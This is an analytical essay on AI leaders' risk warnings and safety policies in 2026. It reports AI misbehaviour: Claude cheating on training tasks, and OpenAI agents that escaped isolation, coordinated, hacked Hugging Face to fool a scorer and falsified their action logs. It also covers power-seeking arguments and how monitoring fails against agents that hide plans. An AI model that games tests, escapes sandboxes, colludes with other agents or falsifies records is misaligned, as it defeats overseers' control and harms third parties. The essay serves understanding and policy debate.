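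His most telling evidence came from an experiment in Anthropic's real training environments. Researchers told Claude not to cheat on its tasks but left it ways to do so. It cheated, and then began to behave destructively in other ways. Amodei said this happened because the model had decided it was a bad person. The researchers solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, because this would help them understand the environments. The original instruction was sensible, so the experiment shows how easily developers could cause misalignment without noticing.

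Anthropic's main remedy is to train Claude on a constitution, a document describing the values and character it should have. Amodei thought that by the end of 2026 Claude could be trained to almost never go against the spirit of the constitution. Interpretability researchers would look inside the model to check whether the training had worked, and companies would monitor models in use and publish what went wrong. He doubted that good AI systems could simply keep bad ones in check, because companies use similar training methods, so their models might all fail in the same way.

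The second danger is that AI helps somebody kill many people, most likely with a biological weapon. Amodei argued that the same person rarely has both the ability and the wish to do this. Someone with a doctorate in virology usually has a career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner can't make a virus. AI could give the loner the virologist's ability. By mid-2025, Anthropic's tests suggested that its models might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas.

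The best objection, in Amodei's view, was that violent people may not want to use biology. It takes months of patience, might infect the attacker and can't easily be aimed at particular victims. He accepted that attacks might not follow as soon as they became possible, but thought this was flimsy protection over several years. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that 10 million people could carry out an attack with AI's help, and that each has a one in 100 million chance of doing so in a given year. That gives an average of 0.1 attacks a year, and the chance of at least one in five years is

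1 − e^(−0.5) = 39%.

Almost nobody in this example would ever attack anyone.

Anthropic's main defence is a set of filters that detect and block answers about biological weapons. They account for nearly 5% of running costs for some models. Amodei worried that competitors could save this money by switching their filters off, an unusually concrete example of how competition could make a direct cause worse. He also wanted companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. An MIT study had found that 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu virus.

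The third danger is that somebody uses AI to seize power, and Amodei thought this probably deserved substantially more worry than terrorism. Dictators today need soldiers and police who will obey them. Armed drones, automated surveillance and personalised propaganda could remove that need, and an AI strategist could plan how to use them. He was most worried about the Chinese Communist Party, then democratic governments, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies, including his own. He wanted to stop sales of advanced chips to China, arm democracies with AI, and forbid them from using it for mass surveillance or propaganda at home.

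Fourth, AI might cause mass unemployment. Amodei repeated his 2025 prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Farm workers replaced by machines could move to factories, but AI may also be able to do the new jobs that displaced workers would otherwise take. He also worried about concentrated wealth. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American GDP, equivalent to about $600 billion today, and Musk already had about $700 billion. Amodei proposed better data, philanthropy and higher taxes, perhaps on AI companies in particular.

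The fifth category covers side effects that nobody can list in advance. People might become addicted to AI, for example, or let it tell them what to do at every moment. This resembles the gradual dependence that Altman described to the bankers in 2025. Amodei had little to suggest except that trustworthy AI might help people anticipate such problems.

Amodei didn't count competition among the five risks, but he said that it makes them harder to solve, both between companies and between countries. Yet he called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep going and nobody had a meaningful way to enforce an agreement. As in his 2023 testimony, he hoped that denying China chips would give democracies time to be careful. He admitted that his remedies conflict, because taking time to prevent misalignment makes it harder to stay ahead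 of dictatorships. His strong fear of a seizure of power, one of the five risks, partly explains why his company kept developing AI.

### Would powerful AI inevitably seek power?

The classic argument for expecting misalignment is that power helps with almost any goal, so a system trained on thousands of different tasks may learn to seek power generally, including in the real world. Amodei objected to treating this as proof that AI will destroy humanity. He called it a vague argument about incentives and said that, in his years of building AI, he had often seen tidy predictions about AI fail.

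He thought the argument rested on a hidden assumption that a model pursues one narrow goal and chooses everything it does as a means to it. Anthropic's research suggested that models are messier than this. A model first learns many humanlike characters from an enormous amount of human writing. Later training seems mostly to select among these, and it can also teach the model how to go about a task. A model that has taken on the character of a decent engineer would write software the way a decent engineer does. Amodei still thought that a model could end up with a dangerous character and some might be power-hungry by temperament. He denied only that misalignment was inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles".

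Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the classic argument, replied that the number of goals makes no difference. A system might score outcomes as

(2 × paperclips) + (3 × staples) + (1,000 × giant clocks)

and so on for a hundred more terms. Extra energy, factories and freedom from interference would raise every term, so the system would have the same reason to acquire them as one that wanted only paperclips. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, quoted this reply and accused Amodei of attacking a strawman. Mowshowitz accepted that current models are psychologically complex, but expected the complexity to fall away as they improved, because it is a way of coping with limitations that stronger systems won't have. If he is right, Amodei's evidence comes from systems too weak to show the problem.

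The best defence of Amodei is that having a reason to seek power is different from acting on it. A programming system might infer that controlling the world's computers would help it finish an app and still simply write the app, because its training shaped it to write code, not to compare every possible way of getting code written. Most people can likewise see that more power would be useful to them, but very few try to seize it.

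This defeats the claim that power-seeking is inevitable, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. Companies now train models on longer and harder tasks and reward them for results, which could encourage them to search for any means that works. Even if one company avoided this, a less careful competitor might build a stronger system that searched this way. Amodei's optimism depends on humanlike habits surviving that kind of training, and nobody could yet test this on the systems he was worried about.

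### What became of the promise to pause alone

Anthropic's original safety framework contained the most demanding promise any leading company had made about misalignment. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pause both development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026, the month after Amodei's essay.

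Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. It has made some commitments to follow those recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so too. These conditional commitments replace its earlier promise to pause alone.

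Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before they ended. The US government had also become less interested in regulation. Some of the safeguards planned for later levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

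The most important reason here is competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *Time* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that if it paused and others didn't, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

That is possible, but it requires a lot. Suppose Anthropic's next model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a rival's has a 4% chance. If both go ahead, the total risk is

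1 − (0.98 × 0.96) = 5.92%.

If Anthropic pauses, only the rival's 4% remains. For the pause to make the world less safe, Anthropic's absence would have to push the rival's risk above 5.92%, an increase of almost half. This could happen if the rival relied heavily on Anthropic's safety research, or if Anthropic's departure greatly weakened the case for regulation. The fact that rivals keep going isn't enough to show that it would. Anthropic's case for continuing is stronger if its own model is very safe, but then it would have no reason to pause.

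In return, Anthropic now publishes a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, with outside review in some circumstances. It also publishes a list of safety goals and grades its own progress, though it says these aren't hard commitments. The new framework is also more specific about recursive self-improvement. One threshold is for AI to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Another is for AI research to double the rate of progress. Anthropic explains that if computing power and better methods would normally make training nine times more effective in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one and make training 81 times (9 × 9) more effective.

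For systems at that level, Anthropic recommends that a developer show that even malicious insiders, explicitly including the chief executive, couldn't use them to cause a catastrophe. Few companies have listed their own leader as a potential threat. The recommendation addresses Amodei's worry about AI companies seizing power.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also by thezvi, reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. The company had always said that it would revise the framework, and it announced the change openly. It also acknowledged that the situation it feared, where a careful developer pauses while others race ahead, had not yet arisen. It therefore withdrew its promise to stop before that promise had required a long pause. Outsiders can reasonably put less weight on any voluntary promise to stop after this.

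### Claude Mythos and the warnings about hackers

In January, Amodei had ranked cyberattacks below biological weapons because they were less likely to kill people and defenders had some hope of keeping up. They became the first of the dangers he listed to affect what Anthropic released. In April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview but said it couldn't release the model to the public yet because it was so much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic first gave it to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software before a wider release.

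Anthropic restricted access to a dangerous ability and gave defenders a head start, as one would expect from a company that fears misuse. It also gave up the chance to sell the model widely. But the restriction brought the company a great deal of attention, and saying that a model is too powerful to release is also a way to advertise it.

On 9 June, about two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with added safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Whether the release was reasonable depends mostly on how well the safeguards worked, but it was at least consistent with a fear of misuse.

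The restriction is much weaker evidence that Anthropic was acting on a fear of misalignment, because it limited who could use a finished model and didn't stop the company from training the next one.

That April, Altman warned of the same kind of danger, in his case cyberattacks and the misuse of AI in biology. Both had appeared in the first of his three "scary categories" in 2025. OpenAI can act on these risks more easily than on his other two categories, because its safety framework already required safeguards for models with high ability in either field. He and Amodei now largely agreed on what was most urgent, although they had disagreed about federal regulation the year before.

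### From disclosure to the power to block a release

In January Amodei was still asking for little more than transparency laws like SB 53. This seems a weak response to a danger that he thought could end humanity. He argued that regulation imposes costs on people who don't believe in the risk and might be right. Rules written too early could require useless tests, which would waste time and turn people against safety laws in general. Disclosure would show lawmakers which dangers were real, so they could write rules for those. He said lawmakers should pass much stronger rules if strong evidence of danger emerged.

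Five months later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei said that this had happened. He wrote that transparency laws, export controls and better data had never been enough, but had felt like "all that was possible" while most politicians saw AI as another consumer app. He said Mythos Preview had proved beyond doubt that AI models mattered to national security. He added that biological risks might soon follow, and that serious risks from autonomous systems might come not long after.

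Amodei wanted the United States to regulate the most advanced models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to undergo tests by a qualified outsider, either a government agency or a private organisation authorised by the government. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model posed unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse its release. To prevent officials from using this power against companies they disliked, he would limit it to those four dangers and add protections against political favouritism.

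The essay also contained measures for dangers that testing a model can't address.

| Danger named in January | What Amodei asked for in June | Could the government block a model over it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems acting against people's wishes | Outside tests for loss of control and automated research | Yes |
| Terrorists and criminals using AI | Outside tests for biological weapons and hacking; strong protection of model weights | Yes |
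| Governments or companies seizing power | A ban on fully autonomous weapons at home; limits on bulk surveillance; more checks on AI companies | No |
| Unemployment and concentrated wealth | Wage insurance, tax incentives to avoid layoffs, perhaps a universal basic income | No |

The division makes sense because testers can find out whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen, but not whether a future president will abuse it. But it means that protection against the danger Amodei considered more worrying than terrorism depends on laws about weapons and surveillance, which Congress would have to pass separately.

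The proposal reversed Amodei's 2024 position on SB 1047, when Anthropic opposed enforcement before any harm had occurred. This reversal is easier to defend than most in this history because he had said in advance what would cause it. Critics can still say that Anthropic helped delay such rules until its models were already dangerous. Amodei admitted that governments' early actions were at least a year behind the technology. The proposed outside tests and power to block a release would also have applied to Fable 5, which Anthropic released that same month on its own judgement.

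One weakness of the power Amodei described concerns misalignment. It applied to releasing a model, but a company can give an unreleased model a great deal of work. He left room for stricter rules if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but thought it was too early to write them. Within weeks, agents that OpenAI was testing were involved in an incident that a rule about releases would not have covered.

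### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had not instructed them to do this. It had started tens of thousands of agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the activity leading up to the main events began in May, and that the main events began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July.

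OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control such systems. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack. At least two models were involved, including an internal OpenAI model that the investigators describe as highly persistent.

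The agents were trying to pass a test. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test's design, so they looked for a general way to fool the automatic scorer. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents could already produce correct answers, but expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI hadn't included that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anybody. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, written before the findings came out, says instead that the agents broke in to steal the answers.

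The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. Some risked their own scores to get information for the group, and one gave other agents hundreds of assignments. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. The investigators found successful falsification, all of it small-scale, in about 7% of the records they checked.

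These findings have limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long records to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable". They didn't examine the earlier incidents or a later one in which agents compromised OpenAI's own systems. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove anything that wasn't public, although the researchers wrote that, apart from the removals noted in the text, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

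The incident is clear evidence for misalignment. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack inside a test, but they targeted a real company to serve a goal of their own, getting a passing score by cheating. No terrorist or criminal was involved, so it wasn't misuse. It was also a small loss of control for several days, because the barriers OpenAI relied on had failed. The evidence that competition played a part is weaker. OpenAI may have supervised its tests too lightly because it was in a hurry, but the investigators didn't study its decisions.

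Both sides of the argument about power-seeking can cite the incident. Yudkowsky's side can say that a harmless goal led the agents to acquire access, allies and secrecy because these were useful, without anyone training them to attack Hugging Face. Amodei's side can answer that the agents showed no sign of seeking power for its own sake, that they were pursuing an artificial score, and that only a small minority of the agents OpenAI had started took part. That isn't very reassuring, though, because the agents did on a small scale what the classic argument predicts, and the main reason the incident wasn't worse may be that their goal was so modest.

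The cooperation between agents also supports Amodei's doubts about using good AI systems to restrain bad ones. Many of these agents were copies of the same models, and hundreds of them went along with the plan. His remedy is monitoring, which the falsified records make harder. Fortune reports that OpenAI now looks much more closely at its agents' written reasoning and the tools they use. This should catch agents that plan openly, as these did, but it will work less well on agents that have learned to hide their plans.

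One of the investigators called the attack a "major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and thought it might be the last one people get. The Decoder reports that Anthropic had described similar incidents, in which agents escaped their closed environments to cheat, and that METR had documented dozens more across the major AI companies. METR wanted companies to log all such cases and let outsiders investigate the worst. In September Amodei used the attack to argue for slowing down.

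### What the employees asked governments to build

On 28 July, between the attack and the publication of METR's findings, employees of leading AI companies published a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. At launch it had 1,134 signatories, including Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The total soon passed 1,200. Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, also signed, as did Google DeepMind's head of AI safety (Fortune, 2026).

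The signatories wrote that society may need more time to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight, but that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI's abilities without stopping it. As thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they were asking for a way to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

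This made the statement easy to sign. Nobody had to delay a model, and the government would do most of the work. But the request does address the central problem with competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to prisoners who would all do better by cooperating but can't trust one another to do it. An agreement to slow down would need a way to check that rivals were keeping to it, and the signatories said the world didn't have the tools. In January Amodei had called slowing down untenable partly because there was no way to enforce it, and by July he was asking the government to help create one.

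The signatories' focus on automated development also suggests they had in mind the danger that AI systems might soon build their successors faster than people could check them. Slowing the whole field would help with that danger, but it would do little to stop a terrorist from using a model that is already available.

Altman supported the idea. He told reporters on 29 July that he had discussed "the need to pace it as the models get more capable" with White House officials, and OpenAI said it had helped shape the statement's wording. Fourteen months earlier, he had told senators that requiring government approval for powerful models would be disastrous. These positions are compatible if he wanted every country to slow down together and feared that an approval requirement would slow only America. He had not yet said what OpenAI would accept if other countries refused to slow down.

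In mid-2026, Hassabis called for action before human-level AI arrives. Acting early makes sense for the second of his two dangers, a system that people can't control, because there might be no chance to correct a mistake. It is also a better plan than waiting for the public to become alarmed, as Pichai had seemed to expect in 2025. According to Semafor, Hassabis and Amodei had both suggested earlier in the year that no company could slow down without help from regulators. When Hassabis stepped down from running Google DeepMind on 5 August, Google was trying to go faster and had made no public promise to wait for the action he wanted.

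## September and October 2026: the dispute over numbers and the call to slow down

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was leaving the industry.

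Coxon thought the danger would come from the systems themselves. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes him as expecting them soon to be superhuman and able to "acquire real power and resources". He thought companies were building them anyway because they were competing with each other. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), he wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. Altman gave Musk much the same reason for starting an AI laboratory in 2015. Coxon thought that a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, and that a private company shouldn't take the last steps towards superintelligence on its own authority.

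Coxon had joined Anthropic only a few months earlier and had never had a job in alignment, so he was not an especially well-placed witness. But his colleagues agreed with him in public, which hadn't happened after earlier resignations. Two other Anthropic researchers called his account "broadly accurate", and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "extreme caution" was needed. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects similar warnings from employees of Google DeepMind. By 13 September Coxon's first post had 169 million views, about 28 times as many as Jan Leike's when he left OpenAI in 2024.

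Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and wasn't clearly on track to find one.

Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reports that some security experts looked at the same events and concluded that the incidents already on record called for tighter oversight, not panic. Their view is compatible with Hubinger's, because an incident can show that a company's security is poor without showing how likely extinction is, and tighter oversight would be worthwhile at almost any probability of extinction.

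### How Hubinger's 10% compares with Amodei's 25%

Amodei's estimate is more than twice that of the head of his own alignment team, but the two estimates are about different things, so they don't show that he is that much more worried. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, also described the danger but gave no number.

| Speaker | Outcome | Period | Probability | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
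| Amodei, September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% | Reportedly autonomous models, national security and job losses |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | More than 10% | Superintelligence that nobody knows how to align |
| Christiano, September 2026 | People permanently lose control, after which most "could die" | None given | He expects loss of control if nobody makes alignment more robust first | Misaligned superintelligence |

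Hubinger's outcome is the narrowest and the worst. Amodei could agree with him, putting extinction at a little over 10% and leaving about 15 points for wars, dictatorships and economic collapse, or he could put extinction at 1%. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a minimum, so his best guess might be 12% or 40%. He didn't name a cause in the same sentence as the number, but what he wrote about alignment makes the cause fairly clear, and he didn't mention terrorists or unemployment.

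Christiano separated loss of control from mass death, two steps that most of these statements combine. As Axios quotes him, he expected people to lose control of a superintelligence built without better alignment, but said only that most people "could" die as a result. Someone who thinks an AI in control would probably leave people alive can be very worried about losing control and still give a low probability of extinction.

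Reporters also mixed up the dates. Coxon had written that people building AI believed it could kill everybody "by the end of the decade", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026). Hubinger's decade runs until 2036. A Reuters story, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026), combines the two into a 10% risk of extinction by the decade's end. If the risk is the same every year, 10% over ten years is

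1 − 0.9^(1/10) = 1.05% a year,

while 10% by the end of 2030, a little over four years away, is about 2.4% a year. The combined version is more than twice as alarming as what Hubinger wrote.

### Altman, from "very low" to "non-zero"

Altman had already refused to give a number on 30 July, when a reporter stopped him on Capitol Hill and asked for the percentage chance that AI would wipe out humanity. TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026) reports that he called the odds "very low" but wouldn't give even a range. He said anybody who could must be better than he was at statistics or at predicting the future. He named the concentration of wealth and power as one of his greatest concerns.

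Three days after Coxon resigned, Altman gave *Fortune* an interview. Asked about a 10% chance of extinction, he said he didn't know how anybody could make such an estimate, but that a risk of that size would be "unacceptable". *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) reports that Altman thought no gamble with humanity was acceptable and would be willing to defy his investors if he had to pause or stop AI development. He also said OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because safety concerns made it a bad time.

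That autumn he also criticised talk of a 25% chance of catastrophe as anti-human. His objection seems more moral than statistical. It makes sense as criticism of anyone who thinks the risk is 25% and accepts it, but it's much weaker as criticism of saying the number aloud, because if the risk is that high, the people exposed to it would want to know.

Altman then wrote on X that AI progress could go very badly in two ways, according to Scribner's *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Axios, 14 September 2026). One is that people lose control of AI, which he said alignment research could prevent only by staying ahead of the models' capabilities. The other is that one person, company or country uses a very powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else. He called the route between them a "narrow middle path".

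This list differs from the one he gave bankers in July 2025. Both include loss of control, but the new list has concentration of power in place of an adversary who attacks with superintelligence. It also omits gradual dependence, which seemed to trouble him most in 2025, unless he now counts that as losing control.

On 5 October Altman told *Vanity Fair* that the chance of AI ending human civilisation was "non-zero". *Altman深度访谈*, 赵's Chinese report of the interview, adds that Altman saw this risk as one reason for founding OpenAI. He conceded that some people use talk of extinction to justify concentrating power, but said this didn't make the risk unreal.

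A risk can be both very low and above zero, so this need not mean that Altman changed his mind, though newspapers could present it as a move from dismissing the danger to admitting it. "Very low" is the more specific claim, and it is an estimate. Altman can't consistently say that nobody knows how to work out the odds and that he knows they are very low. His emphasis did change. In July he reassured a reporter, and by October he was describing a catastrophe that his company might have to stop work to prevent.

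### Do the numbers mean anything?

Altman's doubt about where a 10% estimate could come from is reasonable. Hubinger had no past cases to base his figure on, and paddo, who took his warning seriously, still called it a belief rather than a measurement. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the fullest case against such forecasts. It draws on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research to argue that experts consistently overestimate risks from their own field, and that forecasts quickly lose accuracy as they look further ahead, becoming almost useless for policy beyond about five years. Human extinction has also never happened before, so its base rate is zero.

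The base rate is the weakest part of the argument. Anyone counting past human extinctions will find none, however dangerous their situation is, and there has never been a machine more capable than its makers to learn from. The point about time is stronger. The post accepts that forecasts over one year, and even five, can be reasonable, and Coxon's date falls within that limit. Hubinger's ten-year estimate is well outside it, although some of the risk he describes could arrive in the first five years. Experts tend to exaggerate the dangers of their own field, which is a good reason to discount what Hubinger says, but an employee of a company about to sell shares also has reasons to play the danger down.

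The best reply to the sceptics is that nobody can avoid having an estimate. A company that trains a more powerful model has decided that the risk is low enough, even if nobody there has written down a number. Altman in effect accepted this when he called 10% unacceptable, because he can't know whether a risk is acceptable without some idea of how large it is.

The estimate does not have to be precise, either. If a one-year delay would halve the risk of catastrophe, and losing the benefits of moving sooner is as bad as a 1% risk of catastrophe, the delay is worthwhile whenever the original risk is above 2%.

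| Original risk (invented) | Risk removed by the delay | Cost of the delay | Worth delaying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12.5 points | 1 point | Yes |
| 10% | 5 points | 1 point | Yes |
| 2% | 1 point | 1 point | Makes no difference |
| 0.1% | 0.05 points | 1 point | No |

In this example, Amodei and Hubinger have no reason to disagree, but the difference between 10% and "very low" could determine whether slowing down is justified. Altman's refusal to give even a range is therefore a bigger problem than his refusal to give a figure. Slowing down is hard to justify if "very low" means one in a hundred thousand, but if it means 3%, he should want to slow down nearly as much as Hubinger does.

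The mathematician Timothy Gowers applied this reasoning to much smaller numbers. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) admits he doesn't know how worried to be and had long been more anxious about climate change, but he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical research on AI safety. If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he wrote, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, or 0.1% of everyone alive.

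This is a good reason for a few mathematicians to change subject, since the world loses little if they are wrong, but it would be a poor reason for a policy that demands large sacrifices. Nobody can tell whether a piece of research lowers the risk by 0.1%, by a thousandth of that or not at all, and when the stakes are this high, someone can justify almost anything by assuming it lowers the risk slightly. So the sceptics are right that arguments about small risks can't be settled with these numbers, but the numbers can still show that a person's words and actions don't match.

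Axios argues that 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty among researchers, but that to everybody else it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing, just before takeoff, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since aircraft engineers can calculate risk from millions of flights and AI researchers have no similar record. It also understates the public's concern, because passengers can get off a plane but people can't opt out of an AI catastrophe.

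### Amodei's two reasons for slowing down

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of nearly 4,000 words. He wrote that AI companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". In January he had called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", but two developments had since changed his mind.

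One was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. This was beginning to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. He warned that, if left unchecked, recursive self-improvement could move faster than people's ability to understand and control the systems, so companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

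Faster research is a problem even if nobody becomes less careful, because safety work may not keep up. If one generation of models takes 12 months to build, and each generation cuts the time needed for the next by a third, the following generations take 8, 5.3 and 3.6 months. If thorough safety work on a new model always takes four months, the fourth model is ready before the work on the third is finished. These figures are invented, and AI could speed up the safety work as well, but a company would then be relying on models it hasn't finished checking to check their successors.

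Amodei's other reason was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He accepted that it hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but argued that a swarm of equally misaligned but more capable agents could have been catastrophic. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

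For this to happen, agents would have to stay as misaligned while they became more capable, and defenders would have to improve more slowly than attackers. Neither is certain, because OpenAI had already tightened its monitoring and companies can use the same models to find and repair their own weaknesses. Still, this warning is much more useful than a p(doom) because it includes a mechanism, a scale and a date. By September 2027, people will be able to see whether agents have reached that level of ability.

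Both reasons concern misalignment and loss of control. In 2023 Amodei had put biological weapons first and treated autonomous systems as a more distant danger. In the new essay he still listed cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among the risks, but they weren't what had persuaded him to slow down. He also still treated competition as something that worsens other risks, not as a separate danger. He wrote that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives," could make the other risks "more acute".

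Coxon and Amodei agreed about most of the causes. Amodei told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." The same day, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quoted him as saying that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. They disagreed about the remedy. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving capabilities, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Both wanted capabilities to grow more slowly, so paddo goes too far in saying that Amodei prescribed the opposite of what Coxon wanted. But Amodei's version leaves much more to the companies.

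### Why he thought a pause made little sense in 2023

Amodei had not signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, and he still thought he had been right. He wrote that the question was always what anybody would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception or hacking, so he thought slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He wrote that current models provided a great deal of information about how alignment succeeds and fails, and that an extra year or two with models like these, before they reached critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk.

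This argument is stronger than it may seem. A six-month pause in 2023 would probably have delayed every later model by about six months, leaving researchers the same amount of time between the first models worth studying and the first dangerous ones. To lengthen that period, companies have to slow down during it.

Amodei's argument explains why a pause in 2023 would have done little for alignment, but not why governments had to wait to develop tests, train inspectors and work out how to verify an agreement between rivals. They could have used a pause for this work, and by September 2026 he needed all of it. He wrote then that society must have a say in how people use AI and that more time for public deliberation was surely a good thing. That was just as true in 2023, and in July of that year he himself told senators how immature the safety tests were.

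### The three steps

Amodei proposed three steps, which didn't have to happen strictly in order.

| Step | Who has to act | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each company | Give outside safety assessors ongoing access similar to that of employees |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democratic countries, with government help | Agree common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress |
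| Global coordination | The United States, other democracies and authoritarian governments | Agree what they can, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify |

Anthropic immediately committed to the embedded evaluators and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. The evaluators, from an organisation such as METR, would check that the company keeps its promises, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. This fills a gap in Amodei's June proposal, which covered only the release of models. If a model misbehaves during testing, as OpenAI's agents did, only someone inside the company is likely to notice in time.

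The evaluators wouldn't slow anything down by themselves. Amodei called the step essential for verifying any promise about pacing, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026), who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the comparison fails. Bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties on a bank that ignores them. An evaluator who finds a problem at Anthropic can report it, but Anthropic decides what to do about it.

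Karpf is right about what evaluators can do alone. But their reports could matter a great deal if companies reached an agreement, because without them each company would have to take its rivals' word that they were complying. In July, employees of the leading companies had asked for this kind of tool.

The second step would slow development. Amodei had objected in January that authoritarian countries would keep going, so this step limits the slowdown to what the democracies' lead allows. If American companies are a year ahead, they can spend up to a year on safety before a foreign rival catches up, or less if somebody steals their models. The plan therefore still depends on keeping the lead, as his proposals had since 2023. It also depends on the companies using their lead for safety despite commercial pressure to use it for products.

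*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that a race to the bottom makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everybody to slow down, and that the company was preparing to sell shares while telling investors its potential market was $30 trillion. He adds in his newsletter that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay the sale. Altman had just said that OpenAI would delay its own share sale.

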